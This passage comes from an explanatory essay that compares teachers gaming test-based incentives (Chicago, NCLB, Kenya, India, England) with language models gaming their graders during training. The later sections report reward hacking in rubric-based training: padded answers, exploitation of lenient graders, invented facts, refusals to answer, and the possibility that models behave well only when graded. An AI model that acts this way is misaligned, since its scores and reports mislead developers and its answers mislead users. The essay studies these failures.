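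This would be expected if schools differed in how hard they prepared pupils for the state test. Good teaching would raise a school's average on every test, while preparation for the state test would raise it on that test alone. Courty and Marschke's test for distortion uses the same idea, though here there are no figures from before the reward. The 20 schools were not representative of the state, and with so few of them the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to 0.5. It is still unlikely to be as high as the correlation between the unrewarded tests.

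### Chicago's two exams

Chicago provides the most detailed evidence, because its pupils were already taking two exams when the city attached consequences to one of them. From 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a year. If fewer than 15 per cent of a school's pupils reached the national average in reading, the city put the school on probation and could dismiss or reassign its staff if results did not improve.

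*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed individual pupils through the change. By 2000, scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.2 higher in reading than predicted from earlier trends and the pupils' backgrounds. The policy almost certainly caused the rise. Scores in other large Midwestern cities without such a policy had moved in line with Chicago's until 1996 but did not rise similarly afterwards, and the weakest schools, which had most to fear from probation, gained most.

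The other exam was the state-run Illinois Goals Assessment Program. Chicago's results on it had been catching up with those of other poor Illinois districts before the policy began, and they kept rising afterwards, but in third and sixth grade they rose no faster than before. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state exam results. Eighth-graders' results did rise somewhat faster from 1996, and the abstract of the published version, Jacob (2005), *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, limits the finding of no improvement to younger pupils.

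In *High Stakes in Chicago*, his summary of the work for Education Next, Jacob warns against reading too much into this comparison. Over the decade, Chicago improved by about the same amount on both exams, which would suggest that the gains were real. Relative to earlier trends, the policy raised only the Iowa scores, which would suggest that they were inflated. Which interpretation is right depends on whether Chicago's pupils would have kept improving on the state exam without the policy.

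There is reason to doubt that they would have, because before 1996 the Illinois state exam mattered more than the Iowa test. Newspapers printed the state results every year, and from 1995 the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Part of the early improvement may have been score inflation, which would have slowed when teachers turned to the Iowa test. Real learning could then have replaced it without visibly changing the trend. Pupils may also have stopped trying on an exam that their teachers no longer cared about. The state exam is therefore an imperfect audit measure.

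### Which questions did pupils get better at?

Jacob also had evidence from pupils' answers to individual questions on the Iowa test. Pupils in some years had sat exactly the same form, so he could see what they had improved at.

| Type of maths question | Rise in correct answers, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Number concepts | 7.1 |
| Computation | 6.8 |
| Data interpretation and estimation | about 5.5 |
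| Problem-solving | 4.3 |

The Iowa test gives a lot of weight to computation and number concepts, which are probably easier to teach. When Jacob adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and their position in the exam, the difference grew, with a gain of 3.9 points on basic skills and 1.7 on complex ones. He found no improvement in some of the narrowest categories, such as choosing a strategy for a word problem.

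In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but much more at the end of the exam than at the beginning. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the exam and by 6.7 in the last fifth. Pupils who used to give up seem to have kept going. Better concentration raises scores without improving reading, so that part of the rise is measure fixation, though a teacher might say that perseverance is worth learning too. More pupils also filled in every answer, but Jacob calculated that guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the gains.

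The uneven maths results raise the question of what counts as real improvement. Jacob quotes Koretz's view that getting better at the questions on a test is of no interest unless pupils have also mastered more of the subject. Jacob disagrees, and argues that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worth knowing, even if her score on a broader exam stays the same.

They are partly arguing about how finely to divide mathematics. Suppose a course has ten topics and the rewarded test covers five. At first, pupils can answer half of the questions on any topic. One teacher then moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones. Another teaches the topics as before but also shows pupils how to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

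| Correct answers | Rewarded test | Same five topics, new format | All ten topics, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More time on tested topics | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Tricks for multiple choice | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The two teachers look equally bad on a broad second test, but a second test of the same topics in a new format shows that the first teacher's pupils did learn something. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* describes the first teacher's approach as a cause of inflated scores, which is correct if parents take the score as a measure of mathematics as a whole. If a principal lists each topic as a separate dimension, the same approach is tunnel vision. The second teacher's approach is measure fixation under any reasonable list of dimensions.

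Koretz and colleagues' test with new formats belongs in the middle column, so its low results are strong evidence of measure fixation in their district. The Illinois exam is closer to the last column because it put more weight on problem-solving. Chicago's younger pupils made slow progress on it but may still have become better at arithmetic, and the results by type of question suggest that they probably did to some extent.

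### Changing who sits the exam

Chicago's schools could also raise their results by changing which pupils counted. The scores of many pupils in special education did not affect whether a school was put on probation. By 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by 14 to 24 per cent, depending on the grade, with the increase concentrated in the weakest schools. Schools also held back more pupils in the grades before those with a compulsory pass mark. The share of pupils repeating second grade doubled in 1997.

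Moving struggling pupils out of the count is another form of measure fixation, because it raises the average without improving anyone's learning. Some of these pupils may have needed the extra help, however. The practice explains very little of the rise in Chicago. When Jacob repeated his analysis with the uncounted and repeating pupils included, the estimated gains hardly changed. He and Steven Levitt also found that cheating by teachers had increased substantially, but it too accounted for only a tiny part of the gains.

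### Subjects that carried no reward

Chicago also tested science and social studies, but the results had no consequences for anyone. If teachers had shifted effort away from these subjects, scores in them should have been lower as a result.

| Subject | Reward? | Gain under the policy, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.23 |
| Reading | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.08 |
| Social studies | No | 0.05 |

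Jacob interprets the slower gains in the unrewarded subjects as a sign that teachers shifted effort away from them. That may be right, but scores in those subjects still rose. Without earlier trends or another city for comparison, the figures fit at least two explanations. Teachers' focus on maths may have limited the gains in science, or pupils' better reading may have increased them.

In the city's better schools, pupils who had been in the bottom tenth nationally gained about 0.18 in maths and nothing in science or social studies, while stronger pupils gained in all four subjects. Schools seem to have concentrated on the rewarded subjects when teaching the pupils most likely to fail those subjects.

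In 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act extended test-based accountability to the whole United States. States had to test reading and maths every year in grades three to eight, and schools that missed their targets faced sanctions. Because the law applied everywhere, researchers had no unaffected schools to use as a comparison. In *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012) instead compared schools in states that already had similar rules, where the law changed little, with schools in the other states.

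Dee and colleagues used surveys in which primary teachers reported how many hours they spent on each subject. The law raised the share of core teaching time that went to reading, English and maths by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week. Science and social studies each lost a little under two points. Total time on the four subjects did not change significantly. This closely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the supply of hours was fixed and only some uses of them were rewarded.

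Many school districts reported a much larger shift. According to the Center on Education Policy (2008), 62 per cent of districts said they had increased time for English or maths since the law, by an average of 141 minutes a week. In 44 per cent of districts, the increase came with cuts elsewhere, including art, music, physical education, lunch and break. Averaged over all districts, the reported increase is nearly 90 minutes, about twice Dee and colleagues' estimate. Part of the difference may arise because the district survey asked officials to recall a change, while Dee and colleagues used teachers' reports of their current week. The district survey also had no comparison group, so it would include any shift that was happening anyway.

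Curriculum narrowing of this kind is good evidence that teachers' attention followed the tests. It is weaker evidence of harm, because pupils might learn as much science in less time if they read better. Dee and colleagues cite work by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, who studied schools on the verge of missing their targets. Pupils there did slightly better in both reading and science on tests that carried no consequences, by up to 0.07 standard deviations. The law also led states and districts to spend about $570 more per pupil, which may have made up for some of the lost time.

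Among the rewarded subjects, reading got most of the extra time. Yet Dee and Jacob had earlier found gains in maths on the national assessment, including 0.23 standard deviations in fourth grade, and none in fourth-grade reading. Nobody was rewarded for that assessment, so the maths gain was real. More hours can't have been the main reason for it, and Dee and colleagues could not identify what was.

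### Two trials of bonuses for teachers

American researchers had to use other cities and states for comparison. In Kenya and India, researchers assigned bonuses to schools at random, so the schools without bonuses show what would have happened otherwise.

In the Kenyan trial, 50 rural primary schools took part in a bonus scheme and another 50 served as a comparison, according to the team's 2008 review, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*. There was plenty of room for improvement, since teachers were absent a fifth of the time, according to the working paper *Teacher Incentives*. The bonuses depended on pupils' results in particular exams. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found that scores rose on those exams but not on unrelated ones. Teachers came to work no more often and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare for the exams. Glewwe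 and colleagues had reported in 2003 that the gains disappeared after the scheme ended.

The response followed the formula closely. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, the designers gave a low score to every pupil who missed the exam. The dropout rate stayed the same, but more of the enrolled pupils took the exam.

In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman describe a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They offered teachers bonuses for better results in maths and language at 200 government primary schools and compared these with 100 schools that got none. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although the bonuses did not depend on those subjects.

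The trials conflict less directly than they appear to, because they tested for different things. In Kenya, the unrelated exams were a check on whether pupils had improved beyond the rewarded exams, and the gains did not carry over. In India, science and social studies scores were a check on whether the bonuses displaced learning in other subjects, but those scores rose too. To check whether pupils had learned more than exam technique, Muralidharan and Sundararaman relied mainly on their own tests, which mixed questions resembling textbook exercises with questions that required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds. Exam technique alone would hardly explain those results or the gains in science.

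### What explains the difference?

The most plausible explanation is that the tests differed. In Kenya the bonuses depended on the ordinary district exams, whose format teachers knew well, so preparing pupils for the format was an easy way to raise scores. The Indian tests included questions that were hard to rehearse.

The prizes also differed. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, which all upper-grade teachers in a winning school shared. In Andhra Pradesh, every point of improvement above a threshold earned money. Teachers who see little chance of winning a contest may not bother to change how they teach. Sharing the reward cannot fully explain the different results, because half of the Indian bonus schools had group bonuses and their pupils improved too. In the second year, however, those pupils gained less than pupils in schools with individual bonuses.

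The type of test may also explain the better science results in India, since progress in reading and maths spills over into science only if it is real.

Spare time does not explain the contrast between Kenya and India. Teachers in both countries were often absent, and the bonus did not improve attendance in either. The Indian teachers were more likely to say they had given extra classes and practice tests. As with the road crews, spare time should protect unrewarded work but not prevent measure fixation, and in Kenya it did not.

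All of these explanations are guesses after the fact. The two trials differed in country, pupils, exams and prizes, and only a trial that varied just the type of test could show how much the test mattered. Muralidharan's later results do strengthen the evidence from India. Pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout the five years of primary school finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.52 in science, so the benefit grew over time.

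### English qualifications with a league-table value

Unlike schools in the American and Kenyan studies, English secondary schools had some choice of exam. For years the main figure in their league tables was the share of 16-year-olds with five good grades at GCSE (the standard exams at that age) "or equivalent". The government counted some vocational courses as several GCSEs. A certificate in nail technology counted as two, and a diploma in horse care as four.

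Schools responded to this exchange rate by entering pupils for more equivalent qualifications, and the number taken by the age of 16 rose from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. In a 2011 review for the government, Alison Wolf concluded that the tables had encouraged schools to steer pupils into courses of little value to employers or colleges. From 2014 the government counted only 125 of more than 3,000 such qualifications, and treated each as worth no more than one GCSE.

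The problem came back on a smaller scale. In 2016 a new measure called Progress 8 compared pupils' results in eight subjects with those of others who had started secondary school at the same level. Many schools then entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in basic computer use that they could teach in a few days. Pupils tended to get much better grades in it than in their GCSEs. The government stopped counting the certificate in the tables from 2018.

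The pupils earned their certificates, and no one falsified a result. But if the goal was for pupils to leave school with knowledge they could use later, a certificate from a three-day course raised the score with little progress towards that goal, which is measure fixation. Replacing history or a language with a long vocational course probably also involved tunnel vision. However, a practical course was the better choice for some pupils, and the growth in entries alone does not show how many.

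England is changing its measures again. In November 2025 the government announced that it would drop the English Baccalaureate, which judged schools by how many pupils took a set of traditional academic subjects. A curriculum review had found that it restricted pupils' choice of arts and vocational courses. The government also proposed to redesign Progress 8 to give creative subjects more room. In the same month Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, began to issue report cards with separate grades for several areas of a school's work, such as inclusion and pupils' wellbeing. It had stopped giving schools a single overall grade in 2024.

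Progress 8 is unavailable for 2025 and 2026 because the primary school tests it uses as a starting point were cancelled during the pandemic. The exam results that parents can still compare for those years depend much more on which pupils a school admits than Progress 8 does.

### Where each case belongs

| Case | Did an audit measure rise with the score? | Did other valued work fall? | Classification |
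|---|---|---|---|
| Koretz and colleagues' district, maths | Little or not at all | Not measured | Measure fixation |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading | By about a third as much, in line with the national trend | Not measured | Mostly measure fixation |
| Texas, fourth-grade maths | Yes, but by less | Not measured | Genuine improvement with some measure fixation |
| Chicago | Not for younger pupils on the state exam; arithmetic probably improved | Unrewarded subjects rose more slowly, and some weak pupils gained nothing in them | Some of both, with real gains in basic skills |
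| No Child Left Behind | In maths, not in fourth-grade reading | Teaching time fell in science and social studies; effect on learning unclear | Genuine improvement in maths, probable tunnel vision |
| Kenya | No | No sign of it | Measure fixation |
| Andhra Pradesh | Probably, judging by unfamiliar questions | No, science and social studies improved | Genuine improvement with spillover |
| English equivalent qualifications | Probably little | Probably, where they replaced academic subjects | Both, to an unknown extent |

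Measure fixation appears more often than tunnel vision in the last column, partly because of what researchers could test. A second maths exam is easy to arrange, but none of these studies measured the things that opponents of test-based pay feared teachers would neglect, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

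## Can the two be told apart in a trained AI model?

Researchers can separate tunnel vision from measure fixation more easily in an AI model than in a hospital or a school. They can keep a copy of the model from before training, give it and the trained model the same questions, and have other graders mark the answers on any quality the researchers choose. In one experiment, medical models showed both problems. The two were linked, because the padding that raised a model's score also made its answers wordier and less relevant.

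### Training against a grader

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further on the kind of work they want it to do. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. The program repeats this over thousands of questions.

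Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe three kinds of grader. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. An AI judge is an existing model that marks the answers. An automatic checker runs tests on computer code or compares the result of a calculation with the known one. Each reduces everything people want from an answer to one score, so answers as different as a valid proof and a made-up argument can both get full marks.

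No automatic checker exists for medical advice, so developers often give an AI judge a rubric for each question. If a rubric has three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third scores 7 out of 10.

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing what the developers wanted. The term covers both tunnel vision and measure fixation, so a report of reward hacking does not show which occurred.

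### Principal, agent and grader

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward in training to an employment contract. Neither can list everything the principal wants, because nobody can foresee every situation, writing everything down takes effort, and some things are too hard to measure.

| In a public service | In training |
|---|---|
| Principal, such as a ministry | The developer |
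| Agent, such as a hospital | The model |
| Performance indicator | The grader's score |
| Money, reputation or job security | Changes to the model's parameters |
| Audit measure | A grader that plays no part in training |
| Staff effort | No close equivalent |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples, one fitting each of Smith's terms. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race, which is measure fixation. Developers of a self-driving car can reward a fast journey without speeding or crashes, but they would find it hard to reward making room for other drivers. A car that became quicker and made less room for other drivers would show tunnel vision.

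The comparison is limited because a ministry's reward has to compete with a hospital's existing interests, while a model starts with none. Training also changes the model itself rather than offering it an incentive, so the effect can outlast the reward. A model that has learned to write long answers keeps writing them after training, when no grader is scoring it, whereas Scottish practices recorded much less once the payments ended.

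Human contracts also come with unwritten terms. A removal worker paid by the box walks round a vase in his way because he knows he would be blamed for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Today's language models are somewhere in between. They have learned from a lot of writing about what people expect of each other, so they start training with many good qualities that the new grader does not reward. Training could erode these qualities, just as bonuses for other results could lead teachers to drop thinking skills they would have taught without extra pay.

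### What is scarce for a model?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, tunnel vision depends on scarce effort. For example, a nurse in the treatment room cannot also be on the telephone. A model does not have limited working hours to divide between tasks, so something else would have to be scarce for it to develop tunnel vision in this way.

Answer length is one possible constraint. If a model may write only 200 words, a sentence on side effects takes the place of a sentence on dosage. But developers often allow much longer answers. In the medical experiment described below, the limit was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average answer in one run grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from roughly 500 tokens to 1,400. For most of that training, the model could add material without cutting anything.

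A model uses about the same amount of computation for each token, so a limit on computation is mostly a limit on the length of the answer and any reasoning before it.

Developers also limit how far training can change the model. They measure the change by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original give to the same text. The training program subtracts a multiple of this distance from the score as a penalty, so a change helps only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the distance as something that training methods use up, much as workers use up hours. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) likewise plots the quality of a model's answers against its distance from the original.

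But a limit on how much training can change a model has a different effect from a limit on working hours. Patients get no follow-up calls if a nurse spends no time on them, whereas a model stays about as tactful as it was if none of the allowed change goes to tact. A tight limit may even protect unmeasured qualities. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations in a run with a loose limit, and by at most 0.007 in two runs with tighter limits.

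This also makes the displacement question easier to answer. Doran and colleagues had to guess how English practices would have developed without the pay scheme. A model doesn't change unless someone trains it, so the original copy shows how it would have behaved without the training.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang assume that an answer has several qualities, that the grader covers only some of them, and that the model responds to the grader. They also assume that the model divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities, and that more effort on a quality always improves it, but by less and less.

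Let *w* be a quality's value to the developer and *r* the grader's reward for it. Let *λ*, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the grader, rather than the developer's real goals, determines the model's behaviour. The model then acts as if a measured quality had weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − *λ*)*w*.

Their main result is that the model's effort on any unmeasured quality, *e*, is at most *e*°, the effort that would serve the developer best. This follows because unmeasured qualities have the lowest weight relative to their value. If one of them got more than its ideal effort, every other quality would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

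Wang and Huang call this relative weight the distortion index. It equals *λr*/*w* + (1 − *λ*) for a measured quality and 1 − *λ* for an unmeasured one. They point out that developers could estimate the index before release because they can inspect the grader, while a ministry cannot inspect the effect of its indicators in the same way.

Suppose the developer values completeness, accuracy and tact equally, with *w* = 1 for each, and *λ* is 1/2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model's effort on each quality is proportional to the square of that quality's weight.

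| Quality | Grader's reward | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 33% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1.25 | 33% | 27% |
| Tact | Not measured | 0.5 | 33% | 4% |

Tact suffers most, as the theorem implies. In the table, accuracy has an index of 1.25 but gets less than its ideal share of effort, because completeness has a higher index and both draw on the same budget. This contradicts Wang and Huang's conclusion that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. The index can still rank qualities of equal value.

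When a model uses tools such as a web browser or a calendar, each tool adds a quality to check. Each pair of tools may add another, since the model can use both correctly but in the wrong order. If every pair matters, ten tools add 55 qualities and a hundred add 5,050. A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred.

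A single overall score is enough to grade the whole task if it gives every quality its proper weight. A model that maximised such a score would do exactly what the developer wanted. Wang and Huang are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that a single score covers only one dimension. The difficulty is finding a grader that detects all the qualities and weights them correctly.

### Does the fixed budget assume the result?

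Part of this result follows from assuming a shared budget. Suppose effort on each quality instead carried its own penalty, so that effort on completeness took nothing from tact. In the example, the model would still give tact only a quarter of the ideal effort, because it acts as if tact were worth half its real value, but the shortfall would no longer depend on the other rewards. A tenfold increase in the reward for completeness cuts tact's share from 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent under a shared budget, but doesn't affect tact when the penalties are separate. The shared budget therefore produces the displacement, while *λ* alone is enough to produce some neglect.

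The value of *λ* is also hard to establish. Wang and Huang suggest comparing how a model behaves when it is under evaluation and when it is not. This comparison would give a *λ* near zero for a model that pads every answer, graded or not, even though training with the grader had caused the padding.

Their theorem also compares the model with an ideal, not with the model before training, so it does not show that an unmeasured quality must get worse during training. If training in the example made the model ten times as capable, tact would get 4 per cent of a budget ten times as large, which equals 40 per cent of the old budget. Before training it might have had a third of the old budget, so the model would be more tactful than it was and still fall short of the ideal.

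*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had already proved a harsher result, using a model in which people care about several attributes of the world but the reward includes only some of them. If the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

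One example is a website that recommends articles. Its owner values advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with about 7 on each of these and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.

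Here too the scarce resource drives the result. If variety used nothing that revenue needed, the system would have no reason to reduce it.

Both theories describe tunnel vision. In Wang and Huang's main model, effort on a measured quality always produces more of that quality, so an empty answer cannot satisfy the grader. They discuss overlong answers but treat length as one of the qualities, where it does not belong because no developer would pay for length by itself. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether measure fixation also occurs.

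### Two failures in the same training runs

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and reported it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject they used a weak grader in one run and a strong grader in the other, and kept all other settings the same. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of the criteria in both subjects.

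They then changed one thing at a time. To find the grader's mistakes, they kept the rubric and had the panel apply it to the same answers. To find gaps in the rubric, they removed it and had the panel compare the trained model with the original.

| Run | New credits that the whole panel rejected | Change in overall quality without the rubric (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
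| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The middle column counts only criteria that the grader had started crediting since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. By the end of the weakly graded medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of these new credits by weight. Models two and four times as large showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

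The weak grader made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. It gave credit for things the answer left out, such as a claim that was only implied or the required reason for a recommendation. It also accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. This is measure fixation, since the score rose for criteria the answers did not meet.

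The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 at the start of training to 0.38 halfway through, so much of the early improvement was real. It then slipped to 0.36 near the end, while the weak grader's score kept rising. The share of rejected credits could rise because real improvement ran out first, leaving mostly mistakes among the new credits, but that would not by itself explain the drop in the panel's score. The model still finished above its starting point on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors.

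*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer model. The training grader's score for the model's medical answers rose to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent and then fell. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training grader's rose. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the two teams overlap and used rubrics from the same collection.

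The panel's objections are weaker evidence in the case of the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on a separate set of answers, and the strong training grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

The grader made fewer mistakes in the strongly graded medical run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

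| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The pattern comes from how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material made up 8.6 per cent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

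By the two-question test, this run mainly shows tunnel vision. Even judges without a rubric found the answers more complete, but other qualities got worse. If nothing else changed, a developer would want answers to be more complete and more concise, so completeness and conciseness both belong on the list of dimensions.

Across the four runs, replacing the weak grader with the strong one removed 58 per cent of the fall in overall quality in medicine and 81 per cent in science. The grader's mistakes therefore seem to have done more harm than the gaps in the rubric. These figures are only a rough guide, since Mahmoud and colleagues carried out each run once, and a strong grader may still make mistakes.

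The ratings without a rubric also need some caution, because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. A patient with different priorities might prefer the original less often. When the judges compared the same two models on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

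The fall may have been smaller on HealthBench because the model's answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length there, compared with 2.8 times on the other questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but that cannot explain the smaller fall, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges did not see them.

### Padding

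Most of the criteria encouraged longer answers, because an extra sentence could earn credit by mentioning something on the list and was unlikely to lose any. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is wrong. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would probably meet more criteria, but it would contain three wrong claims, and the reader would have to search through thirty.

The data fit this account. As the model's answers to a given question met more of the rubric's criteria for including things, they grew longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not change. These correlations do not prove that the rubric caused the extra errors.

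Some of the added material was useful, which is why completeness improved, but some was empty. The share of safety disclaimers (such as advice to consult a doctor) that the answers supplied rose from 26 to 60 per cent by weight, while the judges' rating for safety fell slightly. This is an example of measure fixation, although the run otherwise looks like tunnel vision.

Padding harms other qualities in a way that the theories above leave out. In a public service, tunnel vision usually takes time away from unmeasured work. Here the model did not need to move effort from conciseness to completeness, because the same sentence that earned the credit made the answer less concise. In such a case, measure fixation causes harm that looks like neglect. Similarly, if the gravel that road crews tip into potholes washed into the drains and blocked them, the streets would flood even though the crews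 spent as much time on the drains as before.

An experiment that raises the length limit could show whether padding or competition for space made the answers less relevant. A higher limit should help if the model was short of room, but would leave the answers unchanged or make them worse if padding was the cause.

But longer answers are not always padding. Wang, Du and colleagues estimated that length accounted for 14 to 30 per cent of the rise in score that two better graders did not confirm. The better graders gave longer answers slightly higher marks when the models were built on Qwen, and lower marks when they were built on Llama, another open model.

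The same experiment suggests that a model does not automatically lose a quality when the grader does not score it. Wang, Du and colleagues trained small models of one to two billion parameters against two graders, neither of which could check facts. Models trained against a grader that gave higher scores to confident detail invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before training. Models trained against the other grader, which gave higher scores to signs of diligence, left 67 to 98 per cent of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

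Neither grader penalised sycophancy, meaning the habit of accepting a wrong answer that the user suggests. If training had a fixed budget of effort, any unmeasured quality should lose effort as training goes on, so sycophancy should have grown worse. It hardly changed, apparently because neither grader rewarded it. The qualities that declined, such as admitting ignorance, were ones that got in the way of a higher score. This result counts against the fixed budget as a general description of training.

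### Qualities that the rubric covers badly

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat questions and sorted the rubric's criteria into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stayed flat. Within that dimension, the score for criteria about conciseness fell steadily.

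They blame the rubrics for giving some dimensions too little weight and leaving others out. If following instructions makes up 70 per cent of a rubric and style 10 per cent, a model that gains 10 points on instructions and loses 30 on style still raises its total by 4. Other dimensions are left out because the rubric for a single question covers only two to five of them.

Under-weighting is not tunnel vision in the strict sense, because the neglected quality does have a measure. The same was true of the Italian regions that gave priority to indicators with money attached. Wang and Huang's index also covers under-weighting, as the result for accuracy shows.

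The count of missing dimensions may overstate the problem, because the rubrics differ from question to question and one model answers them all. If half of the rubrics reward a clear style, the model may also write clearly when it answers the other questions. This would not help with a quality that no rubric mentions.

Xia and colleagues also report a decline in factual reliability, but it appears only after a statistical adjustment that removes what reliability shares with other dimensions. A fall in the adjusted score means that reliability did worse than expected from the other scores, which can happen even if unadjusted reliability is level or improving. The evidence on conciseness is stronger because those scores fell without any adjustment. The model's results on a separate chat test also peaked at 71 per cent and then fell to an average of 67 per cent late in training, but they remained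 above the 62 per cent it scored before training.

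## Which better describes models trained against a few alignment scores?

Which term fits better depends mainly on how many tests the developer trains against and how good the graders are. Training against a single benchmark has produced measure fixation, while training against several has improved behaviour on new tests as well. Signs of tunnel vision, such as models following instructions less well, are small or uncertain. The evidence does not rule out that some models behave well only where they expect a grader to reward it.

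### Four possible answers

An alignment score is a model's result on a test of one wanted or unwanted behaviour, such as deception. Suppose a developer trains a model until it scores well on tests of deception and sycophancy.

If the result is tunnel vision, the model really has become more honest and less sycophantic, but it has become worse at something the developer didn't score, such as taking care with private information. The medical model whose answers became more complete but less concise is a precedent.

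If the problem is measure fixation, the model has learned what the tests look like or what the grader rewards, and it deceives people as much as before in other situations. One argument for this answer is that a model has no fixed working day that would force it to drop unmeasured work, while training gives it thousands of chances to find a flaw in the grader.

A third answer is that both tunnel vision and measure fixation occur, in proportions that depend on the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues found this when they changed only the grader.

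The optimistic answer is that neither tunnel vision nor measure fixation occurs, because different kinds of good behaviour come from a general disposition and improve together. The main argument for this is that bad behaviour spreads from one setting to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, cite experiments in which models that learned to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated settings.

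| Answer | New tests of the trained behaviour | Valued behaviour without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Improve | Gets worse |
| Measure fixation | Do not improve | No particular change |
| Both, depending on the grader | Improve if the grader is broad and accurate | Gets worse where the scores reward something that conflicts with it |
| Neither | Improve | Improves |

### Several benchmarks for each failure

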